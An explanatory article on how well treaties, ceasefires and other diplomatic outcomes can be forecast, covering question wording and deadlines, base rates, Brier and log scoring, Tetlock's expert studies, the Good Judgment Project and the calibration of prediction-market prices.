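# How well treaties and other diplomatic outcomes can be forecast

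## What is being forecast, and by whom

Forecasts of diplomatic outcomes are estimates of whether governments will reach an agreement, bring it into force or abandon it by a given date. The agreements include arms control treaties, nuclear deals, climate accords and ceasefires. Other forecasts are about whether leaders will hold a summit. Journalists and regional specialists have long made such forecasts in words. Since about 2011, researchers and companies have also collected large numbers of forecasts stated as probabilities, which can be compared with how often the events happened.

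A typical question is "Will states A and B sign a treaty on X by date Y?" The stage of agreement specified in the question, the deadline and the exact wording can affect the answer as much as how well A and B get along.

### Stage, deadline and wording

An agreement usually moves through talks, a framework that fixes its main points, signature, ratification (approval under each state's own law), entry into force and then years of compliance or breach. One example is New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed on a framework in July 2009 and signed the treaty on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it on 22 December 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. A 2009 forecast of "a treaty by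 the end of 2010" would have been right if it meant signature or Senate approval, which came nine days before the deadline, but wrong if it meant entry into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so a forecast of full compliance would have failed while the treaty was still formally in force.

Deadlines matter in a similar way. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, offered a deadline ladder, a set of questions about one event with different deadlines, on a US–Russian nuclear deal. The deadlines were the end of 2025, 4 February 2026 (when New START was about to expire), the end of June 2026 and the end of December 2026. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one, but the probabilities can differ widely. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives the prices of contracts on a US strike on Iran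 as they stood on 21 February 2026, a week before the strike: 0.20 for a strike by 28 February, 0.63 by 31 March and 0.75 by 31 December. A reader who saw only the price for the earliest deadline would have concluded that traders thought a strike unlikely.

The probability in a deadline question also falls as time passes and nothing happens. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of information leaks in prediction markets, models this with a constant hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. With time τ left, the probability is 1 − e^(−λτ). An event with a 10% chance over a year has about a 5% chance after six quiet months, even if no forecaster has changed their mind. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, showed the end-of-2026 contract on a US–Russian deal at 5% on 19 August 2026, down 11 points in a week. Under the constant-hazard model,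 the passage of time accounts for less than one of those points, so traders had revised their view of the deal, or at least of its timing.

The answer to a forecasting question also depends on its wording. Under the Polymarket question's rules, which the mirror site Struct reproduces, a treaty, framework or memorandum on nuclear arms control would count, as would an extension of New START, provided both governments publicly announced a concluded agreement. Talks would not count, and ratification was unnecessary. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 2/5/26* (2026), a digest of nuclear news, included one headline reporting that Washington and Moscow had agreed to observe New START after its expiration and another reporting that President Trump would not extend it. If the first report was right, a question about whether the two countries would keep to the old limits had the answer yes that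 day, even though they had not signed a new treaty. To resolve the Polymarket question, somebody had to judge whether the reported understanding was a concluded agreement that both sides had announced.

Forecasters had a much easier question about the same two states five years earlier. GJ Open's *Will the New START treaty be extended by Russia and the U.S.* (2021) appeared in January on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and closed as Yes on 3 February. A question about a new treaty by the same date would have closed as No.

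A preposition can change the answer to a forecasting question. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) distinguishes events "before" a date from situations "as of" a date. A ceasefire that begins in May and collapses in June counts as a ceasefire before July, but not as of July. Resolving a question means deciding, under its written criteria, whether the event happened. Metaculus, another public platform, compares those criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't account for them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

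### Rare and politically contingent outcomes

"Rare" here means that there are few comparable events, perhaps a handful in a generation. An outcome is politically contingent if a few governments or leaders can decide to bring it about or prevent it. New START's expiry was both rare and politically contingent. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits after it lapsed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Trump said in October 2025 that this sounded "like a good idea", and in an interview published in January 2026 he said "if it expires, it expires". Forecasters could not have used warhead counts to determine which remark to believe.

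Central-bank meetings are also decisions by a few people, but they have a date, a short menu of options and a public that expects an answer. Fan and colleagues compared 51 scheduled rate decisions with unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, including strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic meetings. One day ahead, Polymarket prices stood at 0.5 or higher for all 51 rate decisions and for 56% of the geopolitical events. (The comparison leaves out events that traders expected and that never came.)

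Slowly changing quantities such as population are even easier to forecast. Most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive today, so a demographer can start by counting them, while a forecaster of treaties has nothing comparable to count.

Many diplomatic questions fall between these types. Climate conferences are scheduled years in advance, and New START had a fixed expiry date, but a forecaster could still know little about what governments would do when those dates arrived.

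### Who forecasts, and where the number comes from

Pundits and area experts mostly forecast in words rather than numbers. Near the end of New START's term, *Beyond New START*, from the London defence institute RUSI, judged that there was "probably too little time" to negotiate a replacement. The forecast was sensible but is hard to score, because readers attach different numbers to "probably". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a damaging misreading of this kind. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's odds of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean something better.

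*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties seven likelihood terms used by US intelligence analysts to percentage bands. For instance, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. They may put a treaty at 10% with low confidence, but may not state both in the same sentence. The low bands are too wide to separate rare agreements by probability. A treaty at 6% and a treaty at 19% are both "very unlikely", although the second is about three times as probable. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding the best forecasters' numbers to the nearest ten points made them measurably less accurate. Bringing finer numbers into the agencies has proved difficult, and *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation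 of American Scientists, attributes much of that difficulty to internal politics.

Forecasting tournaments require numerical forecasts from the start. The best known ran from 2011 to 2015 under IARPA, the research arm of US intelligence, with five university teams. The Good Judgment Project won it each year. Thousands of its volunteers estimated the probabilities of over 500 events, and it called the top 2% of each year's forecasters superforecasters. The project then combined the individual estimates into one forecast. In outline, it converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean and raised the result to a power estimated from past data. A power above 1 pushes the forecast towards 0 or 100%. The reasoning is that people who each hold different evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

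Public platforms use simpler rules for combining forecasts. GJ Open shows the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts (the median, for questions that resolved before 19 August 2022). Metaculus takes a median that weights recent forecasts more heavily and leaves out bots by default. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which grew out of Foretell and INFER, started with a plain mean of all forecasts, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The programme has since closed, but RAND keeps a read-only archive, with 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions.

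The rule for combining forecasts matters most when an event is unlikely. Suppose five people give a treaty 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 30%. Their mean is 8% and their median is 3%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 4%, and raising that mean to the power 1.5 (chosen here for illustration) brings the forecast below 1%. Any of these figures could be reported as the crowd's forecast. Platforms also sometimes depart from their usual rule. The 35% on Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025), a question about the talks stage, was an unweighted figure from 100 forecasters, with bots included.

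Prediction markets produce probabilities without requiring anyone to state one. Traders on Polymarket buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the best offer to buy is $0.34 and the best offer to sell is $0.40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%. When the gap exceeds ten cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead. The displayed figure can therefore be imprecise for an unlikely treaty, since offers of $0.02 and $0.08 would appear as 5%.

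Reading the price as a probability also assumes that traders are risk-neutral and that money today is worth the same as money later, as Fan and colleagues state. The second assumption introduces little error over a few weeks, but over ten years the error would be too large to read the price as a probability. If safe investments pay 4% a year and the market pays no interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth about $0.68 now. Even a trader who was certain that a treaty would never come would not pay more than that for a share in No, so the price of Yes could be as high as 32% without giving that trader a reason to correct it. With four months left, the distortion is a little over one percentage point.

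AI systems are the newest source of forecasts. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a language model forecasts from a question, its resolution criteria and a summary of web searches. One question is whether the 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July. The criteria exclude intercepted missiles, artillery fire, cyberattacks and anything done by proxy groups, so a model or person forecasting whether the ceasefire will break in the everyday sense is answering a different question. The search summary dates from October 2025, three months after the deadline, and includes a verdict on how the question must have resolved. Past questions are an easy way to test such systems, but the results say little about forecasting ability if the model can read the answer.

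### Base rates and reference classes

The usual advice to all of these forecasters is to start with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable cases and periods. The set of past cases is called the reference class. Mellers and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether one-off political events have a reference class at all. They trained forecasters to consider several classes before looking at the details of the case.

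A treaty forecast can depend mostly on the choice of reference class. One example is whether the United States, Russia and China will sign a treaty limiting their strategic nuclear arms within ten years. One reasonable class is strategic arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, which cover the same weapons and two of the three parties. The two governments signed six between 1972 and 2025: SALT I (1972), SALT II (1979), START I (1991), START II (1993), the Moscow Treaty (2002) and New START (2010). Six in 54 years is an average of one every nine years. If that rate holds steady, the chance of at least one more in a decade is about 67%.

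The other reasonable reference class is agreements of this kind with China as a party. NTI notes that China has never joined an agreement to limit strategic nuclear arms, so the observed rate is zero. Forecasting a zero chance would be overconfident, since every first treaty comes from a class with no earlier ones. A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 54 years without an agreement, it gives a 1 in 56 chance of one in the next year and about 15% in the next ten. Many would consider even that too high. Deep Cuts, a project on nuclear arms control, calls a multilateral deal of this kind "a completely novel case" and impractical under present conditions.

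So the starting estimate for the same treaty is 67% with the US–Russian class or 15% with the Chinese class, before considering current politics. SALT II and START II never entered into force, so if the question is about entry into force, the US–Russian class has only four successes and its rate falls to about 52% per decade. Counting only the years since 2010 leaves no new treaties. The Chinese class seems the better starting point because the treaty would newly require China's consent, but that is already a judgement about the politics. Some practitioners would rather avoid yes-or-no questions about rare events. One forecaster in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, who builds his baselines from historical data series, thinks such questions yield less insight than forecasts of quantities.

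A base rate is also the simplest benchmark for a forecaster. According to Fan and colleagues, 74% of the yes-or-no markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No, so a person who knew nothing and always answered No would have been right that often. Forecasts of treaties and ceasefires are useful only if their probabilities come closer to what happens than that kind of rule does. The question is over what horizons, and for which kinds of agreement, they do.

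## How forecasts of rare events are scored

Since always answering No is so often right, researchers score a forecaster's probabilities instead of counting correct answers, most often with the Brier score. Each outcome y counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the mean squared gap between forecast p and outcome over n questions:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2018. He was still president then, so the forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36. If he had been ousted, it would have scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

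The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still use it, and a score of 0.30 on his scale is equivalent to 0.15 on the more common scale from 0 to 1.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something they didn't believe. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of

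(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Scores with this property are called proper.

The log score is also proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 5% forecast of a treaty scores 0.05 if the treaty fails to appear and 3.0 if it appears. The log score differs most from the Brier score near 0 and 100%. If two governments sign a treaty that one forecaster gave a 1% chance and another gave 0.1%, the forecasters' Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite log score, which no later success can offset. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score partly for this reason, since 19% of the forecasts in their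 data were 0 or 100%.

The Brier score can rank a flat denial above a cautious warning. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score (0.100) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125). *The problem with the Brier score* uses this example to argue that the score cannot be trusted for rare events. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a milder reading. The score depends only on the size of the error, which is 10 points in one case and 15 in the other, while people also care about its direction. Under the log score, the 25% forecast does better. That ranking is often more useful for treaties, because a ministry that hears 0% has no reason to prepare.

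### A hundred treaty questions

Suppose four forecasters answer the same 100 questions, each asking whether certain governments will sign a treaty by a given date, and five of the questions resolve Yes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denier: 0% every time | 0.0500 | −5% | infinite |
| Base-rate forecaster: 5% every time | 0.0475 | 0% | 0.199 |
| Selective forecaster: 40% on ten questions (four happen), 1% on ninety (one happens) | 0.0339 | 29% | 0.122 |
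| Overconfident forecaster: 90% on the same ten, 1% on the same ninety | 0.0589 | −24% | 0.197 |

The selective forecaster's squared gaps are 4 × 0.36 for the expected agreements that were reached, 6 × 0.16 for the expected ones that failed, 0.98 for the surprise, and about 0.01 in total for the other 89 questions. They add up to 3.39, or 0.0339 per question.

The denier scores 0.05 without knowing anything about treaties, because No is nearly always the right answer to these questions. Yet that Brier score, like the other three, looks excellent next to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, and even next to the superforecasters' average of 0.093 in the data that Friedman and colleagues analysed.

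Raw scores on different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, as Hoessly shows with simulated patients. A model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points got a median score of 0.064, where lower is better. A model that gave each person's exact probability of smoking got a worse score, 0.168, because about 26% of people in the data smoked and only 7% had osteoporosis, which made smoking harder to predict.

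The skill score corrects for some of this by comparing the forecaster with a reference:

skill = 1 − BS / BS(reference)

Forecasters are usually compared with one who gives the base rate every time. If a share ȳ of the events happened, the base-rate forecaster's error is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 here. The selective forecaster's error is 29% smaller.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand that there will be exactly five treaties. A reference forecaster who used a reference class in which treaties were more common, and so said 15% every time, would score 0.0575. Against that reference, someone who said 5% every time would have a skill score of 17%, even though their forecasts don't distinguish likely treaties from unlikely ones. A published skill score therefore means little unless the reference is also stated.

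The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. Group the questions by the probability they received. Let nₖ be the number of questions that received probability pₖ, and oₖ the share of them that happened. Then

BS = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is calibration error, the gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which Murphy called resolution. It grows as the forecaster better separates questions with different outcomes, and it lowers the score. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions.

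In the example, uncertainty is 0.0475 for all three forecasters. The selective forecaster has almost no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.0136, which is subtracted from uncertainty to give a score of 0.0339. The overconfident forecaster sorted the questions in the same way, so discrimination is again 0.0136, but saying 90% when 40% happen adds a calibration error of 0.025. A reader who knew this forecaster's record could correct the error by treating every 90% as 40%, which would make the forecasts about as good as the selective forecaster's. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so a similar correction would not improve its forecasts.

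### How little a few cases prove

If a forecaster correctly gives each treaty in a series a 10% chance, the probability that all of them fail drops below 5% only once the series reaches 29 treaties (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). With forecasts of 5% it takes 59 treaties, and with forecasts of 1% it takes 299. Washington and Moscow signed six strategic arms agreements in 54 years, so a forecaster's whole career could produce too few outcomes to show much about the accuracy of such forecasts.

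An agreement is much stronger evidence about which forecaster is better than a year without one. If one forecaster always says 10% and another always says 1%, each year without an agreement favours the second by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. One agreement favours the first by a factor of ten, which cancels about 24 years without one, so a single agreement can reverse their ranking.

A hundred questions is a small sample when only five resolve Yes. If two of the selective forecaster's four expected agreements had fallen through at the last moment, the skill score would have dropped from 29% to about −3%. This could happen without any misjudgement, because when ten independent events each have a true chance of 40%, two or fewer happen about one time in six. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide by weather forecasters,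 warns that skill scores are unstable on small sets and that rarer events need larger ones. The skill score is also a biased estimate when the base rate is the reference, according to *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (2008).

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but treaty questions often aren't. If talks on a treaty collapse, every question in a series that differs only by deadline resolves No, so 29 such answers are evidence about a single collapse. Questions about different treaties can also be linked, for instance when a new president opposes all of them.

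If the errors on n questions all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, a standard correction is to count the questions as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty questions then count as about two if the correlation is 0.5 and about four if it is 0.2.

Large studies make such adjustments. Friedman and colleagues had 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people, but these covered only 380 questions, and they used the question as the unit of analysis. Fan and colleagues likewise grouped 1,551 Polymarket contracts into 338 deadline ladders and treated each ladder's prices on a given day as one forecast of a date. Neither adjustment accounts for links between different events, so the effective number may be even smaller.

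### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to check forecasts after something dramatic has happened, asking who foresaw the financial crisis or the breakthrough at a summit. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this habit rewards bad forecasters.

In one simulation, a quantity varied around a mean that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean and predicted it. An "extremist" also knew the mean but always added 2.5, a very large exaggeration on this scale. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The result was the same when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and the researchers graded them with log scores.

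The same reversal occurs on the hundred treaty questions if we include a forecaster who says 90% every time. On the five questions that ended in agreement, this forecaster has a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.48 for the selective forecaster. On all hundred questions, the same forecaster scores 0.77, far worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. A newspaper that interviewed forecasters only after treaties were signed would always favor the one who says 90% every time, because it would leave out the questions that ended without agreement.

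The dilemma is worst where events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the good forecaster still scored better on extreme cases when the known mean accounted for most of the variation. If little about a treaty can be known in advance, a good forecaster will rarely give it a probability far above the base rate, and will look bad whenever a treaty is reached.

Giving extra weight to events that happened rewards forecasters for overstating their probabilities. Lerch and colleagues point out that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If errors counted ten times as much when a treaty was signed as when it wasn't, a forecaster who believed the chance was 5% would get the best expected score by forecasting 34%.

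*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast probability. Of the treaties to which the selective forecaster gave about a 40% chance, four in ten came about, which matches the forecast. Grouping by outcome instead gives an average forecast of 32% for five treaties that all came about, which wrongly suggests a bias against treaties. Studying only important treaties does not distort the results, as long as researchers choose them before anyone knows the outcomes.

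### Recall and false alarms

Recall, which meteorologists call the hit rate, is the share of actual events that a forecaster had given at least a 50% chance. It is easy to understand, and it reflects something governments care about, which is how often an agreement would have taken them by surprise. Polymarket prices a day ahead had a recall of 56% for geopolitical events.

Recall is calculated only from events that happened, so it raises the forecaster's dilemma again. The enthusiast, who says 90% every time, has a recall of 100%. The selective forecaster, who has the best Brier and log scores in the group, has a recall of zero because none of the events that happened were given a probability of 50% or more. Raising the ten forecasts from 40% to 90% would lift recall to 80% but make the Brier score worse than the denier's.

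Recall should be reported with a measure of false alarms, and there are two common ones. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by the event. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that had a warning. WMO gives the example of a made-up year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 dry days correctly forecast. The hit rate, or recall, is 78%, the false alarm ratio is 32% and the false alarm rate is 15%.

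For rare events, the false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate can be very different. If the selective forecaster's 40% counts as a warning, recall is 80% and the false alarm ratio is 60%, but the false alarm rate is only 6% because it divides the false alarms by all 95 non-events. A diplomat deciding whether to act on a warning needs the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong.

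The choice of threshold matters as much as the forecasts do. Meteorologists avoid choosing one by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. It is 0.87 for both the selective forecaster and the overconfident one, because the measure ignores calibration.

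Experts may have professional reasons to tolerate false alarms. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues expected specialists to overstate the dangers that make their field important. They note that expertise adds no predictive value if each hit comes with many false alarms.

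### Can a probability for a unique event be wrong?

An old objection to scoring these forecasts is that a treaty between particular governments at a particular time happens once or not at all, so the outcome can't show whether the probability was right. If a forecaster gave the treaty a 20% chance and it happened, the forecaster can say that 20% events sometimes do. Friedman and colleagues trace this objection to John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities were worthless unless they came from plenty of reliable data, and to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know."

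A single outcome can't show that a probability forecast was wrong unless the forecast was 0 or 100%, but many forecasts can be tested together. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty separate treaties, about ten should be concluded. If thirty are, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

Friedman and colleagues also tested whether precise percentages carry information by rounding forecasts and measuring the change in accuracy. Rounding every forecast to one of two values, equivalent to "likely" and "unlikely", made Brier scores 31% worse on average. They also rounded forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, and did the same for the matching range near 100%. This made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. Across all forecasters, scores became 3% worse on average but improved slightly at the median. The difference between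 a 3% and a 10% forecast therefore seems to be informative when it comes from a very good forecaster, and much less so when it comes from others.

A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster, but it doesn't show that any particular probability was accurate. The base-rate forecaster in the example is perfectly calibrated and still gave 5% to every treaty that was signed. A record also supports new forecasts only so far as they resemble the old ones. The tournament questions in this test included a Russian election, Chinese growth and a North Korean nuclear test, and people answered them on average 76 days before the questions closed. Good calibration on those questions is decent evidence that someone can forecast a treaty vote next month, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast a treaty ten years away.

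## What tournaments and markets show within a year

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large test of political experts' forecasts in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The test collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and each worked alone. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to total 10. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead, and even one year is long by the standards of later tournaments.

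### Experts and the dart-throwing chimp

Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert in the book did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. The book is best known for a stronger claim that it didn't quite make, that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Gardner and Tetlock used the chimpanzee comparison themselves, but Tetlock and colleagues later complained that reviewers eager to expose false expertise had often exaggerated how badly the experts did. After British politicians cited the book as a reason to ignore expert opinion on Brexit, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

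A forecaster who knows something can also score close to chance. Suppose a forecaster with no information gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, this forecaster gets 0.67 on every question. An expert who puts 90% on one outcome and 5% on each of the others has to be right 62% of the time to match that. If this expert were right 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as chance, their score would be worse.

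Overconfidence of this kind was the book's main finding, according to Tetlock's interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. When the experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. The problem was worst among experts who applied one big idea to many subjects, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs. They did much worse than random guessing. The "foxes", who drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves, beat random guessing and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish foxes from hedgehogs.

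For treaties, whether experts can beat simple extrapolation matters more than whether they can beat chance. Experts had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models did far better than the experts. There is rarely enough data to build such a model for a treaty, but a forecaster can always use the simple rule that governments with no agreement today will still have none at the deadline.

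In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were unfair to the experts, because leaving out "dumb" ones to avoid bothering them also removed subjects on which they already agreed. He concludes that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but that the study doesn't show they are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. This seems right, and it affects how the results apply to treaties. Specialists would find many treaty questions silly, such as whether two hostile states will disarm by Christmas, and would probably do no better on them than anybody else, since everyone would do well.

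### The IARPA tournament

Questions in the IARPA tournament generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Participants had shorter horizons than Tetlock's earlier experts, and they also had the advantages of being able to update their forecasts and, in many cases, working in teams. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the better performance came from better forecasters.

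According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), the project's combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. Superforecasters, the top 2% chosen each year, were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. Luck must have helped some of them qualify, but about 70% kept the title the following year, compared with the roughly 2% expected if luck alone had decided the ranking.

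Friedman and colleagues give scores for different groups of the project's forecasters. They also measured how much accuracy each group lost when they replaced its percentages with the midpoints of the seven official likelihood terms, or with three levels such as "low", "moderate" and "high".

| Group | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score | Average loss with seven official terms | Average loss with three levels |
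|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.162 | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.8% | 17.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 0.032 | 6.1% | 236.1% |

Superforecasters' mean error was about half that of untrained individuals. Their median error was much lower than their mean, which indicates that they did extremely well on most questions and badly on a few. A forecaster who gave an 18% chance to an event that didn't happen would have an error of 0.032, which was the superforecasters' median. Unexpected treaties would be among the few bad misses, and we can't tell from an average over all questions how many such misses a forecaster would have.

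The losses from rounding support the case for stating percentages, but mainly for the best forecasters. Rounding to the seven official terms reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%, so an agency staffed by average forecasters would gain little by replacing those terms with percentages. Superforecasters lost more, and Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability. Practice, an hour of training and teamwork were associated with finer distinctions, while education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy.

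Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the project's success to identifying talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best together and combining the forecasts with new algorithms. The contribution of the algorithms is the least certain. AI Impacts reports that they helped ordinary forecasters most, and that one superforecaster beat the combined forecast in the second year. An expert interviewed by AI Impacts thought that the gain from pushing combined forecasts towards 0 or 100% was a fluke. This method would usually improve scores a little but occasionally make them much worse, for example when governments signed a treaty whose probability the algorithm had pushed down to 1%.

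None of these margins is specific to negotiations. Friedman and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics to test whether precise percentages were more useful on some subjects than others, and found little difference. The study measured the share of accuracy that forecasts lost when rounded, which can be the same on an easy topic as on a hard one, so the result does not show that forecasters were equally accurate on every topic.

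Individual questions about agreements, such as those on extending New START, US–Chinese nuclear talks and a new US–Russian deal, are a poor substitute for a score across the whole category. They cover different stages of agreement, and there are too few of them to show which forecasters understood the negotiations better.

### Analysts with access to secrets

Intelligence analysts can read intercepted messages and embassy reports, which might help them forecast negotiations better than volunteers do. In 2014, Mandel and Barnes examined geopolitical forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports and found them "surprisingly well calibrated", in the words of Friedman and colleagues. Good calibration alone doesn't show skill, however, and the finding may not extend to officials in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers about 2,000 national security officials,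 treats overconfidence among them as a problem to combat.

American intelligence analysts had their own prediction market, which allows a more direct comparison. According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project beat that market by 25 to 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. The figure does not prove that superforecasters are better than intelligence analysts, though people often cite it as proof. AI Impacts took it from a seminar rather than a published analysis. The winner was the project's combined forecast, so the result compares two systems for pooling judgments as well as two groups of people. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited "superforecasters" and later changed this to the project's "best-performing aggregation method".

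The same review warns against assuming that anyone labelled a top forecaster will do well. In the Foretell tournament, one team's relative Brier score was four times better than the official "top forecaster" team's.

A 25 to 30% margin over all questions also doesn't show whether classified information helps forecast treaties. Such information is probably of little use for forecasting Chinese growth, but it might be very useful for judging whether a foreign minister has permission to sign. If analysts lost badly on the first kind of question and won narrowly on the second, the volunteers could still appear to have won clearly overall.

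### Political prices sit too close to 50%

Public prediction markets provide far more data. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. It examines whether events priced at, say, 70 cents happen 70% of the time, and how this varies by subject and time left until the contract closes.

Le fits an equation relating the price p to the actual frequency P:

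ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. A value of b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so likely events are underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced. When a is 0, one corrects a price by raising its odds to the power b, much as the Good Judgment Project did with its combined forecasts.

Political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50 cents. Multiplying their log-odds by a factor b makes them match how often events happened, and b was 1.83 between two days and a month before closing and 1.73 further out. A political price of 70 cents a week ahead therefore corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Applying the correction to an agreement more than a month away turns 20 cents into 8% and 10 cents into 2%. Sports prices were close to accurate in the last two days, but their b was 1.74 beyond a month. Weather prices in the last few hours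 were too extreme, with b as low as 0.69. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45.

On Kalshi, political markets had by far the largest calibration error of the six subjects but also the best Brier score, 0.119. Their prices separated events that happened from events that didn't better than prices in any other subject, which more than offset the calibration error. That error adds 0.024 to the score, so perfectly corrected prices would score 0.095. Part of the good score surely comes from trades made in the final days or hours, when the answer to many political questions is nearly known.

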